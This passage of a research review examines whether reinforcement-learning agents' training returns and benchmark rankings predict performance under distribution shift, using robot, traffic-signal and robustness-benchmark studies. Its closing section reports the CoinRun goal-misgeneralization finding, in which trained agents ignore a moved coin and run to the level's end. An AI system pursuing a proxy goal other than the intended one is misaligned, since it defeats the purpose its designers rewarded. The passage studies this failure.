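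Träuble and colleagues ran 960 reaching policies, ten for each of 96 encoders, on the real robot without further training. The cube was red, a colour from training, but the photographs differed enough from simulated images to count as new to the encoder. Policies with higher OOD2 return in simulation tended to do better on the real robot. So did policies whose encoders scored well on OOD2 colours and, especially, on real photographs.

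Reconstruction error on familiar images also correlated weakly with performance on the real robot, although it was unrelated to OOD2 return in simulation. Images can therefore be new to the encoder in different ways, and a score that does not predict return under new colours can still be somewhat useful for real photographs.

The experiment used two cube positions and a little over 2,000 episodes, or about two per policy. That is very few for ranking individual policies, so noise probably weakened the correlations. Each encoder had about 20 episodes, so the evidence is better for choosing an encoder than for choosing among policies that share one.

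The researchers then selected 50 policies whose encoders had high scores on real photographs and tested them on the real robot, with green and blue cubes at four positions. About 80% of them brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. Träuble and colleagues call this transfer "zero-shot" because none of the policies trained on the real robot, but the selection did use labelled photographs of it. The test had no comparison group of policies with low-scoring encoders, so it doesn't show how much the selection helped. A few pushing policies, selected in a similar way, also moved the cube to its target on the real robot.

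### Near-perfect scores in training

Almost all reaching policies solved the task in training, so range restriction may affect their correlations. It might explain the missing relation between ID and OOD2 return in two ways.

One possible explanation for the weak correlation between ID and OOD2 return is noise in the 200 test episodes. The random starting distance adds to this noise, because a finger that starts further from the cube can earn more. But ID return correlated with OOD1 return, so it contained some real information. OOD2 return cannot have been mostly noise either, because by the attenuation formula a score that correlates with another at 0.80 must have a reliability of at least about 0.64. Noise may have weakened the correlation, but it is unlikely to have hidden a strong one.

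The other possibility is that the differences in skill were real but small compared with the encoder errors, as in the model with three errors. In that case, adding half-trained policies to the population would produce a positive correlation, so Träuble and colleagues' result would apply only to policies that have already solved the task.

The pushing task is a partial check on whether the narrow range of reaching returns explains the lack of correlation, because pushing returns varied more. In the model, increasing the standard deviation of the skill error from 1 millimetre to 4 would raise the correlation between ID and OOD2 from 0.22 to 0.67. In the experiment, ID return did not correlate with OOD2 return in pushing either, so the narrow range is less likely to be the whole explanation.

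The check is not conclusive, because pushing also demands more from the encoder. Touching a cube doesn't require information about its rotation, but lining it up with a target does, and the encoders often got rotation wrong with new colours. Encoder errors may therefore have grown along with the differences in skill. The correlations between encoder scores and return were generally weaker in pushing. Träuble and colleagues attribute this to the harder task, but pushing also had fewer policies.

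### Shared encoders, one algorithm

If the 4,800 reaching policies were independent, a rho of 0.03 would be significant at the 5% level. Because they share encoders, counting the 240 encoders instead is safer, and this raises the threshold to about 0.13. For the 96 encoders in the pushing task, the threshold is 0.20. By this standard, the correlation of 0.12 for one disentanglement measure is no longer significant. The correlation of 0.80 for the score on OOD2 colours remains strong, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.85. A grouped bootstrap would give a more reliable interval.

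The encoder score cannot help someone choose among 20 policies trained on the same encoder, because all 20 have the same score. Training return might still help. In the model with three errors, policies on the same encoder have the same encoder error, so it cannot change their order. The correlation between ID and OOD2 return is therefore higher among these policies (0.45) than across all policies (0.22). Real encoder errors may not simply add to the others, so the true correlation among policies on one encoder could be lower.

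Computing the correlation separately for each encoder would settle the question. Another option is to subtract from OOD2 return the part predicted by the encoder score, then correlate the residual with ID return. Dittadi and colleagues announced the release of all the trained encoders and policies, so other researchers could run either analysis without training anything.

All the policies were trained with SAC, so the results don't test rankings of algorithms. Träuble and colleagues expect similar results with other algorithms, because PPO and another common method had performed much like SAC on a similar pushing task when given the exact state of the scene. But that comparison didn't include the encoder and measured average performance. An algorithm could match SAC on average and still react differently to wrong inputs. The encoders were all variational autoencoders, and the researchers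 conjecture that their results extend to other types.

### A changed body

The encoder test applies to shifts in appearance. If the finger's joints became heavier, the images might look the same and the encoder would score as well as before, but the policy could still fail.

In *Out-of-distribution generalization of internal models is correlated with reward*, Mann and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of shift by changing the length and mass of simulated agents' limbs. They compared a policy trained by reward on the original bodies with what the paper calls an internal model, which was trained without reward on states and actions recorded from the same bodies. The models' prediction performance on the changed bodies correlated with how much return the policies lost. The encoder test likewise linked a prediction task to agents' behaviour under the same shift.

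If this correlation holds across agents with the same changed body, a researcher could use the models to choose an agent. But if it holds across different changes of body, it could arise simply because larger changes are harder for both policy and model. The researcher could then use the models to identify dangerous changes, but not to choose an agent.

*DMAP* (2022), a later paper on controlling simulated bodies whose limbs vary in length and thickness, notes that such changes greatly reduce the performance of agents trained only on the original body. It draws a new body for each training episode, so the training distribution includes many of the altered bodies.

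## Traffic signals: rankings of methods across 164 intersections

All the robot-finger policies came from one algorithm, so they could not show whether a ranking of algorithms carries over to new conditions. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested this with traffic signals. The researchers trained four learning algorithms at each of 164 intersections and compared them with two conventional controllers. Three of the four algorithms had beaten one of the conventional controllers at the single intersection used for the reported scores, but both conventional controllers beat all four algorithms over the full set of 164.

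### A task as a family of environments

A signal controller decides which movements through an intersection get a green light and for how long. Intersections differ in their lanes, speed limits and traffic, so "traffic signal control" refers to a large family of environments. Researchers usually train and test on only one or a few of these. Jayawardana and colleagues call this problem task underspecification, and they found the same practice in research on autonomous driving, chemotherapy and chemical reactions. Researchers often choose the environment arbitrarily or simplify it, and methods tend to score better in simplified environments.

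The proposed remedy is to score each method over the whole family:

overall score of method R = Σ pᵢ · s_R,i

Here s_R,i is the score of method R on variant i after training on that same variant, and pᵢ is the variant's importance weight, with all weights adding up to 1. The weights can reflect how common each variant is, or a traffic engineer might give busy urban intersections more weight.

The weights can decide which method wins. In this invented example, the scores are delays, so lower is better.

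| Intersections | Weight | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Large | 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.97 |

A is better at 90% of the intersections but loses overall because it does so badly at the large ones. In a city with weights of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02, A would win by 0.88 to 0.97. Jayawardana and colleagues saw similar reversals when they applied five random sets of weights to a pole-balancing task. PPO was the best method under one set and the worst under another.

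### Six methods in Salt Lake City

The researchers grouped 345 signalised intersections in Salt Lake City into 164 types. They described each type by its number of lanes, speed limit, lane length, traffic inflow, and left- and right-turn lanes, and weighted each type by how often it occurs. The score is the average delay per vehicle relative to that under an untuned fixed-time controller, so a score above 1 means the method does worse than that controller.

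The six methods come from RESCO, a benchmark that Ault and Sharon (2021) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*. Two involve no learning. Fixed-time control repeats a cycle of preset green times, which were tuned here. Max-pressure control gives the green light to the traffic movements with the greatest "pressure", roughly the queue waiting to enter minus the queue on the road ahead. Among the learned methods, IDQN estimates the future reward of each choice of green light, and IPPO uses almost the same network but trains it with PPO. MPLight learns from pressure readings, and MPLight* adds more sensor data.

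Jayawardana and colleagues give both rankings in their conference slides. The reported ranking comes from rerunning the methods at one intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany.

| Method | Reported rank | Rank over 164 intersections | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pressure | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| IDQN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| MPLight | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| IPPO | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed time | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| MPLight* | 6 | 5 | 1 |

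IPPO's reported score was 0.84, better than untuned fixed-time control, but its average across the 164 intersections was 1.7, the worst of the six methods. Very poor scores at a small share of intersections could explain this average. If IPPO had scored 0.84 at 90% of intersections by weight, an average of about 9.4 at the rest would bring the overall average to 1.7. Jayawardana and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a performance profile, which shows how a method's scores are distributed over the family.

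They also caution that their results are not evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals. The fixed-time controller was tuned, whereas RESCO keeps each learning algorithm's hyperparameters the same in every scenario. If the learned methods kept those settings in Salt Lake City, tuning may explain part of the difference.

### What six points can show

The squared differences add up to 24, so rho = 1 − 144/210 = 0.31. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 are concordant and five discordant, so tau = 0.33. If the two rankings were unrelated, a rho at least this high would occur 28% of the time. With six methods and no ties, rho must reach 0.89 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, so these data are consistent with either a moderate relation or none.

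Most of the disagreement comes from the fixed-time controller, which rose from fifth place to first. Without it, rho for the other five methods is 0.90. Among the four learned methods alone, the only change is that IPPO and MPLight* swap places, and IDQN is the best in both rankings. So a user who had already decided on a learned controller would have made the right choice from the single intersection, while a user deciding whether to adopt learning at all would have been misled. (Removing a method after seeing the results proves nothing about the general strength of the relation, but it does show where this value comes from.)

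The reported ranking is uncertain. In Ault and Sharon's original results for the same Ingolstadt intersection, IPPO had the lowest delay of the learned methods, at 19.9 seconds per vehicle against 21.5 for IDQN. Those figures came from each algorithm's best training episode, averaged over five seeds, but IDQN did better than IPPO over the last ten episodes. Standard MPLight failed to converge at this intersection and did worse than MPLight*, but it outperformed MPLight* in the later rerun. At a single intersection in Cologne, IPPO's best delay was 55.1 seconds, the highest of the learned methods, while IDQN's was 26.0.

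Some of the change between one intersection and 164 may therefore be noise from training. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such noise changes a ranking. They ran four algorithms 250 times for every setting in each of six small environments, then simulated 10,000 papers that each used far fewer runs to tune and compare the algorithms. With three runs, the simulated papers ranked the algorithms incorrectly 7% of the time in the easiest case and 54% in the hardest. With 30 runs, the highest error rate was still 22%. A family-wide score is less affected, because averaging over 164 separately trained controllers removes much of the noise from individual runs.

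### Cartpole, pendulum and half-cheetah

Jayawardana and colleagues repeated the comparison on three standard control tasks, giving every variant equal weight. They changed the masses, lengths, gravity and forces in cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart); the mass, length and gravity in pendulum; and the gravity, torso mass and friction in half-cheetah.

| Task | Variants | Ranking on the standard variant | Change over the family |
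|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 576 | Four-way tie at the maximum | PPO, then TRPO, DQN and ARS |
| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first |
| Half-cheetah | 120 | SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3 | PPO and TD3 swap places |

Rho is 0.8 for half-cheetah and undefined for cartpole, because the reported cartpole scores are all the same. The standard cartpole is too easy to distinguish the four methods, but across the family of variants, PPO solved 61% optimally and TRPO 56%, and all four methods struggled on about 17%. Variants on which every method fails equally make all the scores worse but do not change the overall order.

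Benchmark suites usually combine several tasks, with one variant of each, but this does not remove the problem. Across all possible suites with one variant each of pendulum, half-cheetah and a task in which a car has to climb a hill, SAC ranked first in 43%, TRPO in 26%, PPO in 19% and TD3 in 12%. SAC also ranked first in the suite of default variants, but another method ranked first in most of the alternative suites.

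### How many variants are enough

Training four algorithms at each of 164 intersections takes 656 runs per seed. Jayawardana and colleagues tested three ways of using fewer variants: random sampling with replacement, random sampling without replacement, and clustering. Clustering groups similar variants, trains on the one nearest each group's centre, and gives it the weight of the whole group. It was generally the most reliable method, and gave reasonably accurate overall scores with about half of the variants.

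When the researchers made intersections with long waits rare by giving them low weights, sampling without replacement often made the methods look better than they were, while high weights made them look worse. Nobody knows before training which intersections will cause failures, although short approach lanes and heavy traffic are warning signs.

The figure of one half probably does not apply to much larger families. With equal weights, the precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many variants it contains, and much less on what share of the family they make up. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across intersections, a sample of 80 has a standard error of 0.08 in a family of 164 and 0.11 in a family of 16,000.

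### Ranking algorithms and ranking trained agents

In the Salt Lake City study, every learned controller was trained and tested at the same intersection, so each score is based on ID return and no trained controller faced a shift. The rank correlation compares how algorithms rank by ID results in one environment and in many, whereas the robot-finger study tested the same trained policies in new conditions. Jayawardana and colleagues draw this distinction and do not study how trained policies generalise.

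A benchmark can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose three algorithms produce the following delays at two intersections, X and Y.

| Algorithm | Trained and tested at X | Trained and tested at Y | Trained at X, tested at Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The algorithms rank in the same order on X and Y (rho = 1 between the first two columns), but the order reverses between the first and third columns (rho = −1). This could happen if A fits its signal timing closely to the traffic it trained on, which helps wherever it can retrain but hurts once the traffic changes.

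The reverse is also possible, because learning a new task and coping with a change after training are different abilities. An algorithm that trains well at X might learn nothing when retrained at Y, perhaps because Y has an unusual layout, and so fall in the ranking there. The controllers already trained at X could still keep their order when a sensor fails or traffic increases.

The choice of test depends on how the controllers will be used. A city that can simulate each of its intersections and train a controller for every one needs a ranking of algorithms. It also needs the out-of-distribution test if it will leave the controllers in place while traffic patterns change. A company that sells one trained controller for use at many intersections depends mainly on the out-of-distribution test.

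A city that retrains must also decide whether to retune the hyperparameters for each environment. Patterson and colleagues compared separate tuning with one shared setting in their six environments. The algorithms ranked the same both ways, but under the shared setting a deep Q-learning agent did worse than random actions in two environments where it had looked reliable. A city that will retrain without retuning should therefore look at results from shared settings.

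### Traffic benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 16,334 signalised intersections in ten US cities. The agents control some of the cars instead of the signals, and the aim is to cut emissions without reducing traffic flow. An algorithm trains one policy for a family of intersections, so the policy has to handle their differences without retraining. The main results come from training and testing within the same city, though training in one city and testing in another would also show how agents perform under a distribution shift.

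| Method | Emission reduction, Atlanta | Emission reduction, Salt Lake City |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 4.47% | 0% |
| DDPG | 2.84% | 2.95% |
| GLOSA (not learned) | 2.30% | 0.95% |
| MAPPO | 1.11% | 0.61% |
| PPO | 0.47% | 0.05% |
| GCRL | 0% | 0% |

The rho between the two cities is 0.29, almost the same as in the signal study, and again one method accounts for the disagreement. The other five methods rank in the same order in both cities, but MADDPG falls from first place to a tie for last. It may have done worse than its score shows, because the scoring rule substitutes the result of ordinary human driving wherever a policy increases emissions or reduces traffic flow, so no method can score below zero.

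Fewer studies have run the second kind of test, in which trained signal controllers face a shift. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) points out that few studies check how learned policies cope with different times of day, weekends or changes in demand. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) ran such a test at one intersection. Learned control reduced delays by 11% to 31% compared with an optimised controller that responds to passing vehicles. A model trained on a single pattern of origins and destinations worked well on similar patterns but did worse on very different ones. This measures loss of performance, but ranking methods would require testing several algorithms under the same changes.

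The broadest such test so far is *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which trained two kinds of controller, DQN and PressLight, on ten road networks and deployed them unchanged under 33 settings. These settings changed what the controllers observed, how their commands took effect, how vehicles moved, or what counted as good performance. Controllers performed worse under all four types of change, and delays in carrying out commands caused the largest typical increase in travel time.

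Al Rafi and colleagues also tested 18 methods for reducing these losses. The losses that remained under the best method correlated at 0.79 between the two controllers, on a logarithmic scale. Each point is a network and setting, so the correlation shows that the same conditions tend to be hard for both controllers, but it can't be used to choose between them. In the settings that changed how commands took effect, the best methods reliably reduced the loss. In the other settings, some methods reduced the loss on one network and increased it on another. A ranking of these methods from a single network could therefore mislead a city, just as a ranking of learning algorithms from a single intersection could.

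## Stress tests of standard agents in 2025 and 2026

Open-source libraries now supply common reinforcement-learning algorithms and tasks in a shared format, so one developer can test dozens of trained agents under the same disturbances. *ARCUS-H* (2026), an independent preprint by Karim Zinebi, did this with PPO, SAC, TD3 and other standard algorithms, and found only a weak correlation between an agent's return and its stability under stress. But it used a stability score rather than OOD return, and the correlation combines agents from very different tasks.

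### The two ARCUS-H correlations

Each ARCUS-H test has three phases of 40 episodes, before, during and after a period of stress. The agent does not learn during the test. ARCUS-H combines five measurements, called channels, into one stability score. An agent counts as collapsed if its score falls below a threshold derived from its own scores in the first phase.

| | First release, March 2026 | Later release |
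|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 9 | 12 |
| Algorithms | 7 | 8 |
| Stress schedules | 4 | 8 |
| Score compared with return | Collapse rate under inverted reward | Stability score |
| Correlation | 0.14 (p = 0.364) | 0.24 (interval 0.11 to 0.35) |

The later release covers 51 combinations of task and algorithm, with ten seeds each and 979,200 episodes in total.

Both correlations are positive but have opposite implications, since agents with higher returns collapsed slightly more often in the first release and were slightly more stable in the later one. The first result is also very uncertain, because its p-value implies about 45 observations, which gives a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.42. The preprint presents the lack of a significant correlation as confirmation that return does not detect fragility, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate correlation.

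The announcement of the later *ARCUS-H* release gives two figures for the share of variance in stability explained by return, 3.7% in a heading and 5.7% in the text below it. The 5.7% figure matches the correlation of 0.24, whereas 3.7% would require a correlation of 0.19.

The announcement also reports that agents move by 74.4 places on average between the return ranking and the stability ranking. The rankings have 255 places, and two unrelated rankings of that length would differ by 85 places on average. A correlation of 0.24 between normally distributed scores would produce an average shift of about 73 places, so the reported shift adds little information beyond the correlation.

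### 255 observations from 51 configurations

The 255 observations come from only 51 configurations, so each configuration probably appears five times, once for each of five types of stress. The published p-value of 0.00011 matches the usual formula for 255 independent observations, but five results for the same agents are not independent, and agents trained on the same task also have much in common. With 51 observations, the interval for a correlation of 0.24 would be −0.04 to 0.48, which includes zero.

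Each configuration has the same normal return for every type of stress, which also limits how much variance return can explain. It cannot explain why a configuration's stability differs between sensor noise and a weakened motor, for example. If half of the variance in stability were between types of stress, normal return could explain at most the other half. The 94.3% of variance left unexplained in ARCUS-H therefore includes differences between disturbances as well as differences between agents.

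Pooling the 12 tasks may also have distorted the correlation or even reversed its sign. But the 51 configurations include only about four algorithms per task, which is too few to estimate a separate correlation for each.

### What a composite stability score measures

In the later release, the five channels are competence, policy consistency, temporal stability, observation reliability and action entropy divergence (a change in how random the agent's actions are). Most of these measure whether behaviour changes under stress, not whether the agent still earns its reward. A walker that shortens its steps on a slippery floor may lose points for consistency while keeping its return. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), some agents trained with a strong preference for random actions learned to stand still, which made them more robust. Such an agent could score highly for consistency even though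 it no longer does its task.

Competence presumably depends on reward, so the composite may partly measure the return it is supposed to be compared with. Suppose the five channels have equal weights and equal variances and are uncorrelated with each other. If return correlates only with competence, its correlation with the composite is its correlation with competence divided by √5. A composite correlation of 0.24 would then correspond to 0.54 for competence alone. If competence measures return under stress, the correlation between ID and OOD return could be more than twice the composite correlation. The actual weights and correlations between channels may be different, but reporting the correlation for each channel would show how strongly return correlates with competence.

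Another difficulty is that each agent has its own collapse threshold. Suppose walker A's stability score averages 0.90 before the stress, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and walker B's averages 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the threshold is the 5th percentile of the earlier scores, it is 0.88 for A and 0.54 for B. A disturbance that lowers both scores by 0.05 makes A collapse, at 0.85, while B passes at 0.65. Consistent agents can therefore have high collapse rates even when they still score higher than the others.

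Separate scores avoid some of these problems. *CORE-RL* (2026) tested a PPO agent on a navigation task for 10,000 episodes per setting, and recorded separately whether the agent missed the goal and whether it exceeded a safety budget.

| Noise in the observed state | Missed the goal | Exceeded the safety budget | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
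| 0.10 | 8.5% | 26.0% | 31.8% |

Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 barely changed the safety failures but multiplied the missed goals by almost seven, which readers could not tell from the last column alone.

### Do the highest-reward agents collapse most?

According to the announcement of the first release, the agents with the highest rewards, SAC and TD3 on MuJoCo tasks, collapse most severely. Collapse rates were 66% to 84% on the MuJoCo tasks and 33% to 69% on classic control tasks such as balancing a pole. But this compares tasks as much as agents, because a simulated animal with several joints can fall in ways that a cart with a pole cannot, whichever algorithm controls it.

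Raw returns are not comparable across tasks, and normalising them does not make the tasks equally easy to disturb. Supporting the claim would therefore require evidence that agents with higher returns collapse more often than other agents on the same task.

The Atari results in the first release have a separate flaw. In training, agents repeated each action for four frames and an episode ended when they lost a life. The test used single frames and continued after a lost life, so even the supposedly normal phase differed from training. In the forum discussion of *ARCUS-H*, Zinebi acknowledged the mismatch and promised to fix it.

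A better comparison is between SAC and TD3 on the same tasks with the same training budget. With noisy observations, SAC collapsed in 92.5% of cases and TD3 in 61.0%. Zinebi attributes this to SAC's entropy bonus, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways. *Viability of Future Actions* varied only the weight on entropy, on a pendulum and a one-legged hopper. On each task, agents trained with a higher weight generally withstood larger disturbances but earned lower returns without them. Both results could be correct if entropy helps with some disturbances and hurts with others. Training SAC with several entropy weights and testing each agent with sensor noise would check this directly.

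### Corrupted reward and frozen policies

One of the ARCUS-H stress schedules inverts the reward, so that a reward of 3 becomes −3. A commenter in the same forum discussion pointed out that this cannot change the tested agents' behavior, because a trained policy chooses its actions from observations alone. Zinebi agreed that only the recorded reward changes and planned to put this test in a separate category.

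An agent that earned 95 before the inversion behaves the same way afterwards, but its recorded return is −95. The rank correlation between normal and inverted return is therefore −1 for any set of agents, apart from noise. On a task where all rewards are penalties, the agent would appear to improve. So the first release's correlation of 0.14, which was calculated from collapse under inverted reward, does not show how well agents cope with a disturbance.

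Corrupted rewards do affect an agent while it is learning. *Robust Gymnasium* added random noise to the rewards of PPO agents during training on HalfCheetah, then tested them without noise. Its results suggest that some disturbance in training may improve the final return. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) also apply noisy or delayed rewards only during training, for the reason the commenter gave. These experiments test how well an algorithm learns from poor feedback, and comparing the resulting agents on the normal task ranks them by ID return.

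### Robust Gymnasium: four points of attack

*Robust Gymnasium* places "disruptors" at different points between the agent and its environment. At each step, the true state s becomes an observed state, the true reward r becomes an observed reward, and the chosen action a becomes an executed action:

s̃ = D_s(s), r̃ = D_r(r), ã = D_a(a)

Another disruptor changes the environment itself. It can alter the agent's body, for example by lengthening the torso from 0.3 to 0.5, or the workspace, for example by adding a second robot arm that gets in the way. The changes can be random or chosen by an adversary, and they can occur at every step, once per episode, or at some other interval.

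The suite has two test procedures. A post-training test introduces the disruption only after training, so it measures OOD return. An in-training test applies the same disruption during both training and testing, so the score is an ID return in a harder environment. PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell in both procedures as the noise increased, but it fell more when PPO had not trained with the noise.

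Most tests of specialised robust algorithms used the in-training procedure. Comparing those results with scores from a clean environment would show whether algorithms keep their ranking when they can retrain, as in the traffic-signal study, but not whether a trained agent keeps its rank when it then meets an unexpected disturbance. The paper also presents its results mainly as learning curves, without the tables of clean and disturbed returns needed to compute a correlation.

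### RobustRLlib: standard and robust methods

Chen and colleagues compared six standard algorithms with 14 designed for robustness, using five training seeds and 20 test episodes per condition. Some algorithms learned online, by acting in the environment, and others offline, from a fixed dataset. The main comparison covered 220 disturbances, each assigned to one of four levels. For the walker, the levels changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction.

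They rescale each mean return R̄ as

score = 100 (R̄ − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

with the same reference values for every algorithm on a task. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher on average at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the strongest, while both groups got worse as the disturbances increased. So robust methods kept their lead as a group, but it halved.

Some of the lead at the mildest level may come from training on those conditions. One of the robust methods, DR-SAC, trains with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10%. On the walking tasks, the mildest tests are at the edge of that range, so the same column of results mixes ID returns for DR-SAC with OOD returns for ordinary SAC.

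The group averages also depend on the share of online algorithms in each group. Two of the six standard algorithms learn online, compared with six of the 14 robust ones. If online algorithms scored 20 points higher than offline ones for reasons unrelated to robustness, the robust group's larger share of them would alone give it a lead of about 1.9 points.

Chen and colleagues calculated two gains to separate the effect of a robust method from that of the algorithm it modifies. The first compares each method with its own base algorithm, where a matching one exists. The second compares the whole family of methods with the average of all six standard algorithms.

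| Family of robust methods | Gain over own base | Gain over standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, modified learning | +5.5 | +9.5 |
| Online, varied or hostile environment | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| Offline, modified learning | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 | +7.6 |
| Offline, generated future events | +2.5 | +9.8 |

The last family has the largest gain over the standard average. All three of its methods build on an offline algorithm called IQL, and their gain over IQL is only 2.5 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 4.9. IQL must therefore be about 7 points above the standard average, so plain IQL would give a user most of the benefit of these methods.

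Part of the gain over the base algorithm could come from longer training rather than the robust method. Two of the online methods, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues followed the training budgets in ATLA's original experiments.

The ranking of individual methods changed with the type of disturbance. In separate tests on the one-legged hopper, DR-SAC did best with changed physics and delays, and ATLA-SA did best with disturbed observations and actions. Methods were not reliably strongest under the shift they were designed for.

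Agents that perform equally well can also differ greatly in safety. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, DR-PPO and a method called SPiDR-PPO both had success rates of 99.6%. SPiDR-PPO stayed within a limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did.

### A calculation from published tables

Chen and colleagues show scores for individual algorithms and tasks only as plots, so the correlation between unshifted and shifted scores cannot be computed from their tables. An older suite, *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), comes closer, with tables for five algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks. It tests each agent over a grid of body masses and, on some tasks, friction. The tables omit the score on the normal body but give the average over the grid and the score in its worst condition.

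The rank correlation between these two scores shows whether the agents that do best on average also do best in the worst case. It is not a correlation between ID and OOD return. The values below for Ant, a four-legged robot, come from the published tables, which scale scores so that TD3 has 0 and M2TD3 has 1. The ranks and rho are calculated from these values.

| Algorithm | Average score | Rank | Worst-case score | Rank | d² |
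|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (standard) | 0.00 | 5 | 0.00 | 4 | 1 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.65 | 1 | 0.06 | 3 | 4 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.69 | 3 | 0.44 | 2 | 1 |
| NR-MDP | 0.44 | 4 | −0.25 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so rho = 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.6. The same calculation for the other tasks gives these results:

| Task | Σd² | rho |
|---|---|---|
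| Ant | 8 | 0.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.7 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.6 |
| HumanoidStandup | 6 | 0.7 |
| Walker | 4 | 0.8 |

The average rho is 0.68, which suggests a fairly strong relation, although with five algorithms only a rho of 1 or −1 would be significant on a single task. The scores also vary a lot between runs, especially on HumanoidStandup, where domain randomisation has a worst-case score of 0.04 with a published spread of 4.1.

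The correlation is less reassuring for someone who needs a single agent. Domain randomisation, which trains on randomly varied bodies, has the best average on all five tasks but the best worst-case score only on HalfCheetah. On Ant, its worst-case score is hardly better than ordinary TD3's. Zouitine and colleagues expected its high averages because it trains on the same range of bodies as the test. Its average over the grid is therefore an in-distribution return.

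### How the correlation changes with shift size

With no shift at all, ID and OOD return are the same quantity, so their correlation is 1 apart from measurement noise. To see what can happen as the shift grows, suppose an agent's return at strength s is

y = x − s·f

where x is its ID return and f is its fragility, the return it loses per unit of shift. If x and f have equal standard deviations and a correlation c, then Pearson's r between ID and OOD return is

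r = (1 − s·c) / √(1 − 2s·c + s²)

| Shift strength s | Fragility unrelated to ID return (c = 0) | Better agents more fragile (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.32 | −0.19 |

At a shift strength of 0.5, the two cases look almost the same. A mild test would make the benchmark ranking look reliable in both, but a stronger shift reverses the ranking in the second.

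Returns cannot keep falling linearly as the tests get harder. Once every walker falls over at the start, their returns are nearly equal, and this range restriction brings the correlation close to zero, whatever its sign was before. In *RobustRLlib*, the robust methods' lead shrank as both groups lost points, which may be an early stage of this effect.

Weaker shifts can instead widen the differences between agents. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) tested agents that control a pendulum with a motor that sometimes reverses their actions. Robust and ordinary agents had similar returns when the motor reversed 0% or 5% of actions, so a ranking from those tests would mostly reflect noise. At 25%, the robust agents' returns were about 129 points higher, with an interval from 95 to 164.

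The ranking of agents can also change more than once as attack strength changes. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength and did not perform well against much weaker or stronger attacks. In a group of such agents, each would tend to do best near its own training strength. The paper's method, which adjusts the attacks during training, gave higher returns than training with randomly varied strengths, both without attacks and at every strength tested, so the order of those two agents would not change.

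Comparing correlations across tasks by shift size is harder, because the levels have no common unit. In *RobustRLlib*, the strongest level for the walker reduces motor strength to 60% of normal, while the mildest level for an offline maze task reduces it to 40%. The size of a change in the input is also an unreliable measure. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that uses camera images and found that strong blur changed the images by only 13% but cut the policy's performance to a third. A change in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much and had almost no effect.

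## CoinRun: agents with full training return that pursue the wrong goal

In most of the tests so far, a disturbance such as sensor noise or a heavier body made the task harder. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) instead moved the coin in the video game CoinRun, which had always been at the end of the level, without making the obstacles any harder. Their agents kept running to the end and generally ignored the coin, although it was the only source of reward. Training return could not have shown this problem, because running to the end and collecting the coin earned the same return in training.

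### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A generator can produce any number of levels, and agents that train on enough of them play almost perfectly on any level it produces.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any, so an agent's mean return is ten times the share of levels in which it gets the coin. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents generally ran on to the end of the level, consistently across training seeds. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal other than the one rewarded in training.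 "Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the network contains anything like an intention.

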